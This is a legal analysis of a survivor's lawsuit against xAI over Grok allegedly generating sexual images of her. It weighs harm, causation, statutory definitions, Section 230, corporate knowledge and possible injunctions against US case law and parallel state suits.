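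These descriptions closely resemble the powerlessness and fear of endless circulation reported in the Canadian Centre's survey, although the alleged source in Jane Doe 5's case was an ordinary photograph. They suggest that a picture can cause such harm without recording any abuse. But the statements were released by lawyers seeking damages, no court has tested them, and they come from too few families to show how common these reactions are.

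The case of the Wyoming woman, Jane Doe 4, is harder to interpret because nobody could say with confidence how much of her distress came from the images alone. Her complaint says that she "entered a period of extreme personal crisis", as Michigan Public reports. It also says that her stepfather had made and traded the images, and that he killed himself two days after police searched his devices and charged him. She was coping with his betrayal and death as well as the images, while helping her mother with the same loss.

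The difficulty is greater for Jane Doe 1 because she had lived with the abuse and its recordings for decades before Grok existed. Studies of survivors like her cover recordings of abuse, while the accounts from the other suits concern people who had no such recordings. Nobody appears to have studied people with both recordings and invented scenes, so the claim that invented scenes worsen an existing injury is inferred from two separate groups.

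### The first objection: an invented scene records no abuse

US courts first treated the circulation of abuse images as a separate harm in *New York v. Ferber* (1982). Paul Ferber, a Manhattan bookshop owner, had sold two films of young boys to an undercover police officer. He argued that the First Amendment protected the sale unless the films were legally obscene. The Supreme Court disagreed and allowed states to ban such material even when it was not legally obscene.

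Part of the Court's reasoning was economic, because a state can hardly stop people from producing the material if others may freely sell it. The Court also called the films "a permanent record" of what happened to the children and held that their circulation made the harm worse. A seller could therefore injure the child in a film without having been present when it was made.

xAI could point out that an invented scene is not a record of anything. The Supreme Court gave that argument some force in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), when it struck down a ban on pictures that merely appeared to show children. Such pictures, the Court wrote, could involve no crime and no victim in their production. But it treated pictures altered to show an identifiable child differently. It left the separate ban on those pictures in place, which nobody had challenged, and observed that they affect the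 interests of real children and are closer to the films in *Ferber*.

In *Doe v. Boland* (2012), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, later upheld an award of $150,000 to each of two girls for that kind of harm. Dean Boland, a lawyer who served as an expert witness for people accused of child pornography offences, had altered stock photographs of them into sexual images to use as exhibits. Nobody had abused the girls to make the pictures, but the court reasoned that the images had harmed them by placing their real likenesses in sexual scenes. The decision does not bind a court in California, but it is close to Jane Doe 1's argument because it concerned invented scenes and the same civil statute.

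Creating an image does not repeat the physical abuse. Lawyers or campaigners who say that an AI image abuses a survivor again are making a comparison that hides how the new injury is distinct. Even if the scene never happened, the image harms her through the use of her likeness, what viewers may believe about her and what she has to live with once she knows. If Grok worked from one of the old recordings, the link to the original abuse would be closer, because the new image would have been made from the record of a crime.

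### The second objection: one more image makes no difference

xAI could argue that a few more pictures cannot have made Jane Doe 1 measurably worse off, since the complaint itself mentions hundreds of thousands of existing files. Doyle Paroline made much the same argument about a woman known in court as Amy, and it reached the Supreme Court in *Paroline v. United States* (2014).

Amy's uncle abused her when she was a child and recorded it. After therapy she seemed to be recovering, and her therapist's notes described her as "back to normal". At 17 she learned that people were trading the images online, and this set her back badly. Her history makes it unusually easy to separate the harm of the abuse from the harm of the trading, because her therapist had recorded her condition after the first and before she knew about the second.

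Paroline had two images of Amy among the 150 to 300 illegal images on his computer. She asked the court to make him pay for all her losses from the trade in her images, about $3.4 million in therapy costs and lost income. Paroline had never met her, and thousands of other people had the same pictures. Her losses would almost certainly have been the same if he had never downloaded them, so under the usual test of causation, he would have caused none of those losses.

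The Supreme Court rejected that result by five votes to four. Every other possessor could make the same argument, so nobody would owe Amy anything for a loss they had plainly caused together. The Court also rejected her claim that one man should pay everyone's share. It told judges to order each offender to pay more than a token amount, based on his part in the harm. Judges could consider, among other things, how many offenders had contributed, how many more the authorities would probably catch, how many images the defendant had, and whether he had passed them on or helped to make them.

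The Court gave judges no formula. Equal shares would have worked poorly, because each offender would owe a victim less the more widely people traded her images. Split equally, $3.4 million would come to $3,400 each for a hypothetical 1,000 offenders, but only $340 each for 10,000. Congress responded in 2018 by setting a minimum of $3,000 for each convicted offender whose crime contributed to a victim's losses.

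*Paroline* answers much of the objection. The harm of circulation consists of many small contributions, and a contribution does not become harmless because others made similar ones. The case also helps Jane Doe 1 because the Court treated making and distributing images as more serious than possessing them, and xAI is accused of making new images and publishing them through Grok's account.

The comparison with hundreds of thousands of files has another problem. Many of those files are copies of the same pictures, and Jane Doe 1 may not notice any difference from one more copy. But she learns from the first image of her in a scene that never happened that people can now make more.

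The objection is stronger when it comes to measuring her losses. In *Paroline*, a criminal restitution case, the Supreme Court assumed that a court could first work out the victim's total loss from the trade in her images. An expert who examined Jane Doe 1 would have to separate the effect of Grok's images from the effect of the earlier images, which had circulated for two decades, with no research on people in her position. The public record contains no earlier assessment, like the one Amy's therapist made, to show how Jane Doe 1 was doing before the new images appeared. If she seeks the fixed sum under Masha's Law, she may not need to prove the size of her loss, but she would face this difficulty if she sought her actual losses instead.

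### Republication as a new injury

The closest legal support for the complaint's claim that every new image is a new injury comes from a lawsuit over a record cover. Spencer Elden, the naked baby photographed for Nirvana's 1991 album *Nevermind*, sued the band and others under Masha's Law in 2021, when he was 30. He argued that the picture was child pornography. A federal judge dismissed the case because Elden had known about the cover for longer than the law's time limit, which was then ten years.

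In *Elden v. Nirvana* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the court hearing Jane Doe 1's case, revived Elden's lawsuit over his picture on a Nirvana album. It compared republishing the picture to reprinting a libel years later, which can damage the victim's reputation again. The victim can sue over the second printing even if it is too late to sue over the first. The court held that each republication of child pornography may likewise cause the victim a new personal injury, so Elden could sue over releases of the album in the ten years before his lawsuit.

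The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether the cover was child pornography. In September 2025 the trial judge, Fernando Olguin, ruled that it was not, comparing it to a family photograph of a naked child in the bath, and ended the case in his court. Elden lost because of what the picture showed, so his loss did not affect the Ninth Circuit's ruling on republication.

*Elden* helps Jane Doe 1 because it treats an injury from a later publication as separate from the original injury, even when the picture is the same. If reprinting an old picture can injure someone again, publishing a different picture of her should do so more clearly. She does not need *Elden* to show that she sued in time, because Congress has since abolished the time limit for claims that had not expired by September 2022, and Grok could not have made any images before then.

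But *Elden* is about publication, while the survivor alleges an injury each time Grok creates an image. If a user made an image in Grok's app and never shared it, *Elden* would offer her little direct help, and she would have to rely on other reasoning, such as the Sixth Circuit's in *Boland*.

Counting each image as a separate injury also poorly matches how a survivor experiences the harm. If a user asked for one picture of her and Grok returned four versions, she would have suffered four legal injuries under the complaint's wording, although she might learn of all of them in one telephone call. The count would still be four if she never learned of the pictures, even though she would have felt no harm unless someone recognised her from one of them.

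## Whether xAI or the user is responsible

Jane Doe 1 can win damages only if xAI itself broke a federal law on child pornography, whatever a user may also have done. Her argument has five premises:

1. The new pictures meet the federal definition of child pornography.
2. She is an "identifiable minor" in them, a term that can include a woman who is now an adult.
3. xAI, and not only a user, produced, distributed or possessed them.
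4. xAI did so knowingly.
5. She suffered a personal injury as a result.

She has to prove each premise on the balance of probabilities, the ordinary civil standard. She can sue even though no court has convicted xAI of a crime. xAI has not publicly answered her complaint, so we can only infer its likely defences from the law and from its arguments in other cases.

### What the statutes require

Masha's Law, 18 U.S.C. § 2255, lets a person sue if she, "while a minor, was a victim of a violation" of one of several federal criminal laws and suffered a personal injury as a result, even if the injury came in adulthood. She can recover either her actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus legal costs. The judge can add punitive damages and order the defendant to do or stop doing something.

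One of the listed crimes is § 2252A, which forbids knowingly receiving, distributing or possessing child pornography. Subsection (a)(7) applies to anyone who knowingly distributes an "adapted or modified depiction of an identifiable minor", or knowingly produces one in order to distribute it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that tracks AI lawsuits, quotes the Tennessee teenagers' complaint, which relies on (a)(7) as well as the bans on distribution and possession. Press accounts of Jane Doe 1's complaint do not list the prohibitions she relies on.

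Under § 2256(8), child pornography is a picture of sexually explicit conduct, including a computer-generated picture, that meets one of these conditions:

- (A) its production involved a real child engaged in that conduct;
- (B) it is a digital picture indistinguishable from one of a real child;
- (C) someone created or altered it so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaged in that conduct.

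"Sexually explicit conduct" means real or simulated sexual acts, or a lascivious display of the genital area. This is much narrower than "sexualised", so the estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of apparent children is not an estimate of how many images were illegal.

An identifiable minor is a recognisable real person who was under 18 when someone made the picture, or "whose image as a minor was used" to make it. Jane Doe 1 was an adult long before Grok existed. She therefore has to show that a picture of her as a child was used to make the new images, so how Grok produced them matters legally as well as technically.

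An edited abuse recording or an edited school portrait would meet this test. A recent photograph of her that Grok made to look younger would not. If Grok had only learned her likeness in training, she would argue that it used her childhood pictures to make the new image. xAI could reply that one picture among billions in a training set is not "used" to make any particular output. No court appears to have decided that point.

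The words "while a minor" in Masha's Law could give her more trouble. xAI could argue that they require the defendant to have broken the law while the victim was a child, which would exclude everything Grok did. She could answer that she became a victim of these crimes as a child, because that is when she was abused and the original pictures were made, and that the statute expressly allows for injuries in adulthood. The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Elden v. Nirvana* helps her, since it let a man sue over album releases from when he was in his twenties. But the judges were deciding whether he had sued in time, not what "while a minor" means.

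She could still pursue her second claim if she loses that argument. Under § 2252A(f), "any person aggrieved" by the prohibited conduct can sue, with no condition about age. She could seek compensatory damages, punitive damages and an injunction, but not the fixed $150,000.

### The history of Masha's Law and the $150,000

Congress passed Masha's Law in 2006 as part of the Adam Walsh Act, though CyberScoop dates it to 2018. Victims had first been allowed to sue in 1986, with minimum damages of $50,000. The law is named after a girl adopted from Russia whose adoptive father abused her and traded pictures of the abuse. Its sponsors complained that a person who illegally downloaded a song could owe three times as much as one who downloaded her pictures. The law raised the minimum to $150,000 and made clear that victims could sue as adults.

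The 2018 date probably comes from an amendment passed that February, which replaced the minimum with the current choice between actual losses and a fixed sum. AFP reports that victims can recover "at least" $150,000 "per violation", but "at least" fits the law's wording before 2018, and whether the sum applies per violation is still disputed.

Suppose Grok made 40 pictures of Jane Doe 1. xAI would owe her $6 million if the fixed sum applies to each violation and each picture is a violation, but $150,000 if it applies to each victim. Her complaint's claim that every new image causes a new injury supports the higher figure. But the statute awards the money to the person who sues, not for each crime, and in *Prewett v. Weems* (2014) the Sixth Circuit allowed a victim only one minimum award, regardless of the number of violations. That court was reading the old wording, and its decisions do not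 bind a judge in California. The current wording, with its single fixed amount, seems if anything to favour xAI more.

On the lower count, $150,000 would matter little to a company worth more than a trillion dollars, so xAI's financial risk comes mostly from punitive damages and the size of the class.

### *United States v. Anderegg*

On 25 August 2026, the day before Jane Doe 1 sued, the Seventh Circuit ruled in *United States v. Anderegg* that possessing AI-generated abuse images at home is protected if they show no real child. Prosecutors allege that the defendant, a Wisconsin software engineer, made hundreds of images of children with Stable Diffusion on his own laptop and sent some to a minor on Instagram. Meta, which owns Instagram, had reported the account to NCMEC in October 2023.

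Prosecutors charged him under § 1466A, a law against obscene pictures of children that applies even if no real child exists. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge but kept the charges of producing the images, distributing them and transferring them to a minor. The government appealed the dismissal and lost.

The appeal judges had to apply three Supreme Court decisions. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects the possession of obscene material at home. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) allows states to punish home possession of pictures that show real children. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court refused to treat pictures of nonexistent children the same way. The government had argued that such pictures encourage offenders, help them groom children, and make it hard to prove that a child in a genuine picture is real. The Court found the link to actual abuse too indirect.

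The Seventh Circuit said the government's arguments against the engineer were substantially the same. The judges admitted to "some concerns about the lines these cases draw" now that AI can produce realistic pictures, but only the Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions. One judge wrote separately that more guidance from the Supreme Court would help (Mealey's, *7th Circuit*, 2026). Two scholars at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also want the law reexamined. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that the scale of AI-generated CSAM warrants reconsidering the reasoning of *Free Speech Coalition*. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, calls on the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

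*Anderegg* would not help xAI much against Jane Doe 1. The government conceded that the engineer's images did not depict an actual child and that nobody could link them to one. The protection also depends on the privacy of a home, and xAI's servers are not a home. Even in the engineer's case, the charges of making and sharing the images survived.

### Invented children, altered photographs and known victims

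The law treats a picture differently depending on whether a real child is recognisable in it and what it was made from.

| Picture | Federal definition | Constitutional position | Who could sue as the person depicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wholly invented child | Condition (B), or the law on obscene images | *Anderegg* protects private possession at home, but not production or distribution of obscene images | Nobody |
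| An ordinary photograph of a real child, altered to be sexual | Condition (C) | *Free Speech Coalition* left the ban in place | The person in the photograph |
| A new scene with a known victim's face | Condition (C), if a childhood picture of her went into it | The same ban applies, and the case for it is stronger if the source was an abuse recording | The known victim |

Jane Doe 1's allegation belongs in the last row. If Grok edited one of the old recordings, she could also rely on condition (A), because the new picture would have been produced from a recording of a real child's abuse. Her case would then resemble the one in which the Supreme Court first allowed states to ban such material.

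xAI could still argue that a new scene records nothing that happened to her and is therefore protected speech. The Second, Fifth and Sixth Circuits have held that the First Amendment does not protect sexual pictures altered to show real children. The Eighth Circuit was less sure that such pictures fall outside the First Amendment, but it upheld a conviction because the government's interest in protecting the child was strong enough. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the court in San Jose, does not appear to have squarely decided the question. Still, xAI would be asking it to break with every one of those courts.

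### Who produced the pictures

Even if the user is guilty, xAI could be too, because two parties can break the same law with the same image. To be cleared, xAI would have to persuade the court that the user alone produced and distributed it.

xAI could argue that the user had the idea, chose the source photograph and typed the request, and that Grok carried it out automatically. The Ninth Circuit accepted similar reasoning about copyright in *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017). Giganews ran servers that stored pictures and passed them on when users asked. The court held that Giganews had not itself copied or distributed the pictures, because its users had started the process.

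But Giganews's servers only handled existing files, whereas Grok generates new pictures. If a customer commissions an illegal painting, both the customer and the artist are responsible for it. The comparison is imperfect, because an artist understands the request and can refuse it, and xAI would say that it had delegated the work to software. That objection is more relevant to what xAI knew than to whether it made the picture.

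It also matters whose computer runs the model. In *Anderegg* the user ran the model on his laptop, so the model's developer had no part in making any particular image. xAI runs Grok on its own systems and receives every request, so it can refuse a request or block a result before anyone sees it.

The statutory definition of "producing" also helps Jane Doe 1, because § 2256(3) includes manufacturing, issuing and publishing. A public reply from Grok's account on X would fit that definition well. Her case would be harder if Grok returned the picture privately in its app, since (a)(7) covers production only when the producer intends to distribute the result. She could argue that sending the picture to the user is distribution, and xAI could reply that giving a customer his own picture back is not. No public evidence shows which of these happened to her, or that Grok made the pictures.

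### xAI's lawsuits against its users

xAI's own lawsuits are the clearest evidence of how it thinks responsibility should be divided. On 14 July it sued the South Carolina man whom it accuses of generating CSAM with Grok. Stanciuc reports that the man had been arrested earlier in the year, and that xAI accuses him of engineering his requests to defeat Grok's safeguards. It wants damages and a permanent court order against him.

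According to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), xAI bases its claim on an indemnification clause in Grok's terms of service, which requires a user to cover losses the company suffers because of his actions. Here, those losses would come from lawsuits by the man's victims. xAI points out in its complaint that its rules forbid "undressing or nudifying real persons" and sexualising children, and that it suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026.

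In the Techdirt article, Mike Masnick objects that xAI is suing a user for using the tool "in a manner that you enabled the tool to work". He adds that Musk promoted the trend of using Grok to put people in bikinis by praising a picture of himself altered that way. Masnick's criticism is fair when applied to images of adults in swimwear, which Musk treated as a joke, but less fair when applied to CSAM, which xAI's rules prohibited.

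A more serious weakness in xAI's position is that an indemnification clause only settles whether the company or its user pays, and victims never agreed to it. If a court ordered xAI to pay Jane Doe 1, the company could try to recover the money from whoever requested the images, but she would not have to wait for that or collect from him herself. The clause assumes that victims' claims could cost xAI money.

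The suits could still help xAI in another way, because if users deliberately disguised their requests, as xAI alleges the South Carolina man did, it is harder to show that the company knew what Grok was making. The Wyoming woman's account of why her stepfather chose Grok would make this easier to show. Stanciuc reports that a case in the High Court in London will also test whether the developer is responsible for what its users make, though under different law.

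### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm, summarises it as immunity for speech that internet companies "distribute but do not create". xAI has not publicly raised this defence against Jane Doe 1, but it is an obvious one to consider.

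A Section 230 defense would be strongest for old recordings of Jane Doe 1 that people posted on X. Section 230 has an exception for enforcing federal criminal laws against child exploitation, but courts have generally read it as covering prosecutions, not lawsuits by victims. A claim that X carried the old files might therefore fail even if X removed them slowly. This may be one reason she sued the companies behind Grok and not X Corp.

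The new pictures are different because anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating information counts as its provider. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a flat-sharing website lost its protection when it required users to answer discriminatory questions, because it had helped create the illegal content. The site kept its protection for an open text box where users could write what they liked.

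xAI could compare Grok to the text box, a neutral tool that a few people abuse. But the words in the box came entirely from the users, and the pixels in a Grok picture come from xAI's model. If someone typed a short request and Grok supplied everything else, it would be odd to call the picture information that the user provided. The argument is a little better when a user uploaded a photograph and asked for a small change, but if the change is what made the picture illegal, Grok still contributed the illegal part.

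Losing on Section 230 early would hurt xAI more than it once would have. In 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in a large case against Meta and TikTok that Section 230 protects companies from liability but not from being sued, according to the Institute for Justice. A company whose Section 230 defence fails before the trial judge therefore generally must go to trial before it can appeal on that ground.

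### What xAI knew

Even if xAI produced the pictures, Jane Doe 1 has to prove that it did so knowingly. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), a case about a related statute, that a distributor has to know that the material is sexually explicit and shows minors. A company normally knows what its employees know. xAI's best defence would probably be that no employee requested, saw or approved any picture of her, and that a model's calculations are not knowledge.

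Law360 summarises her complaint as alleging that xAI "knowingly" allows Grok to create such images. There is plenty of evidence that the company knew about the problem in general. Silverman reports Oregon's allegation that xAI has sent NCMEC more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation since 2025. Oregon also alleges that xAI and X Corp. together sent 220,234 reports in January 2026, up 88% from 116,850 the month before. Like xAI's own count of its reports, these totals do not measure what Grok made. xAI could also know that some users make CSAM without knowing that a particular picture is CSAM.

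She could try to close that gap with the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which deliberately avoiding the truth counts as knowing it. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the defendant must have believed there was a high probability that a fact was true and taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Neither carelessness nor recklessness is enough.

An allegation in Virginia's lawsuit would help the survivor argue that xAI is responsible. According to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), an Associated Press report, xAI's published instructions told Grok to "assume good intent". A jury could see that as a decision not to question users' intentions. It could also see it as an ordinary attempt to keep Grok from treating innocent customers as suspects, and the same instructions prohibited CSAM.

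xAI's reports to NCMEC count against wilful blindness, because a company that avoids the truth does not usually send it to the authorities. Their quality is in dispute, however. Oregon alleges that fewer than 13,500 of the 135,000 reports, or about 10%, initially gave investigators enough information to act on. In the Wyoming woman's case, Techdirt reports an allegation that xAI sent NCMEC the original photograph in February but not the more than 7,000 images that Grok had made from it. The company also allegedly did not respond when police asked for those images and for information that would have identified her stepfather. If that is true, xAI knew about at least some of the abuse in her case. Nothing comparable is public about Jane Doe 1.

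xAI's November statement could also matter. Silverman reports that the company said its classifiers examine each request before Grok makes a picture and each result afterwards. xAI was describing its current practice, and did not mention comparing uploads with hash lists. If it did compare them and found a match with Jane Doe 1's series, and Grok produced a picture anyway, xAI's records would be strong evidence of knowledge. If it made no comparison, she would have to argue that it chose not to check.

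It would be simpler for her to show that xAI knew about the images if someone outside the company had notified it. The complaint mentions removal requests as one way people found CSAM of her "on xAI". If the Canadian Centre had told xAI that a particular picture showed a known victim, and xAI had left it online for another week, the company would have known what it was distributing that week, even if it hadn't known when Grok made the picture. The dates of any such notices could therefore matter as much as Grok's logs.

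The remaining premise, personal injury, is less doubtful if the other premises hold. The Ninth and Sixth Circuits have both recognised that such pictures can injure a person long after childhood or without any physical abuse.

### Rulings in the January suit

No judge has ruled on these questions in Jane Doe 1's case, but xAI has lost all three procedural rulings in the January suit over altered photographs of adults, which is in the same courthouse.

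Judge P. Casey Pitts let the four plaintiffs keep their pseudonyms, and on 30 July he declined xAI's request to undo that order. *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* (Kim, 2026) reports that he found the plaintiffs' fears of harm and retaliation reasonable. Jane Doe 1's reasons for anonymity are at least as strong, since people who trade the recordings of her abuse might try to find her.

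xAI also wanted the January suit moved to Texas and paused while related criminal proceedings continued. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that the judge refused both requests on 28 September. His decision does not bind a different judge in her case.

The request for a transfer relied on X's terms of service, which since November 2024 have directed users to sue in the Northern District of Texas, according to KQED. xAI said that three of the plaintiffs had each twice clicked "Got it" on a notice about the terms and had kept using X. Three judges in the California district had already enforced the clause in other cases. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had not produced a picture of either sign-up screen or shown which plaintiff saw which one, and that one man had opened his account in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to later changes.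 Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that X's choice of court was "a form of judge shopping", because the company's headquarters are not in the Texas district.

The fourth plaintiff, South Carolina Roe, is the closest comparison with Jane Doe 1. Roe is not alleged to use X, and the pictures her father allegedly made of her never appeared on X. A contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it, though courts sometimes hold outsiders to one, mainly when they rely on the contract or are closely connected with someone who signed it. Jane Doe 1 relies on federal statutes, not on any promise in X's terms, and her injury would be the same if she had never opened X.

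Whether she has an X account is not public. If she does, xAI could argue that she agreed to sue in Texas over anything connected with the service. She could reply that agreeing to terms for reading and writing posts has nothing to do with what Grok made from records of her abuse. The same dispute could divide the proposed class, because some members will have clicked "Got it" and others will never have used X.

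### State and city lawsuits

Governments have taken a different approach. On 16 January, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) announced the California Attorney General's demand that xAI immediately stop the creation and distribution of CSAM and non-consensual sexual images. In March, Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) accused xAI, X Corp. and SpaceX of breaking the city's consumer-protection law and asked for civil penalties and an injunction.

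Oregon and Virginia followed on 23 November with separate suits in their own state courts. The Oregon Department of Justice accused the companies of promoting X and Grok as safe while failing to stop Grok from making such images, in its announcement *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026). Silverman reports that Oregon points to X's stated policy of "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation. Virginia alleges that X's statements in January about its new limits on editing were misleading because people could still make the images in Grok's separate app and website. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, with the number of violations to be proved at trial, according to OPB. Oregon wants the company to give up its profits from the tool, Nanguneri reports in *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X* (2026).

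These suits avoid the hardest parts of Jane Doe 1's case, because a state that accuses a company of misleading its customers does not have to identify a child in any picture or prove that an employee knew about the picture. Section 230 is a weaker defence to such a claim, because the company wrote its own statements about safety. But the states have to prove that those statements were misleading, and penalties would go to the government, not to Jane Doe 1. Evidence that emerges about Grok's safeguards could still help her, and so could a state injunction that made the tool safer.

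### What a court order could reach

Jane Doe 1 also wants the court to stop Grok from making more abuse images and to have existing ones destroyed. Both statutes she relies on allow such orders. Press reports differ on how much she wants destroyed. According to Daily Journal, the request covers all the CSAM that xAI allegedly generated, while AFP reports that it covers any illegal material the company holds. AFP's broader version would include old recordings in xAI's training files and in users' uploads.

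An injunction must tell the defendant clearly what to do, so an order that merely repeated the law against child pornography would be of little use and open to challenge. A judge could instead require specific measures, such as checking every upload against hash lists or refusing sexual edits of real people. xAI could object that engineers should choose its safeguards, and the plaintiff could answer that these measures are already standard at other companies.

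The order might also protect only Jane Doe 1. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges should not give broader relief than the plaintiffs before them need. Unless the judge certifies the class, xAI could argue for an order limited to images of her. Hashes would make it simple to block copies of her known series, but blocking new scenes would require software that recognises her face as a child. Someone would have to give xAI, or a body working with it, a reference for comparison, and she may not want the company to hold one.

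The files could not be destroyed at once, because they are evidence. Her lawyers need Grok's logs and outputs to prove that it made the images, and the police may need them for prosecutions. Federal law also requires companies to preserve for a year any material they report to NCMEC. A judge would probably have the files secured first, let people who may lawfully handle them make the comparison, and only then order them destroyed.

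The order would bind the two X.AI companies under whatever names they now use, along with their employees and anyone who knowingly helps them disobey it. X Corp. is not a defendant, so removing public posts might require its cooperation or a separate claim. This lawsuit cannot reach copies that users have downloaded, whoever made them.

Destroying training files would not change the trained models, which a judge would have to order xAI to retrain or withdraw. The US Federal Trade Commission obtained a similar remedy by agreement in 2021, when the photo-storage company Everalbum settled by promising to delete facial-recognition models it had developed with customers' photographs. A court would be much less likely to impose such a remedy on xAI over its objection without proof that images of Jane Doe 1 were in the training data of a model still in use.
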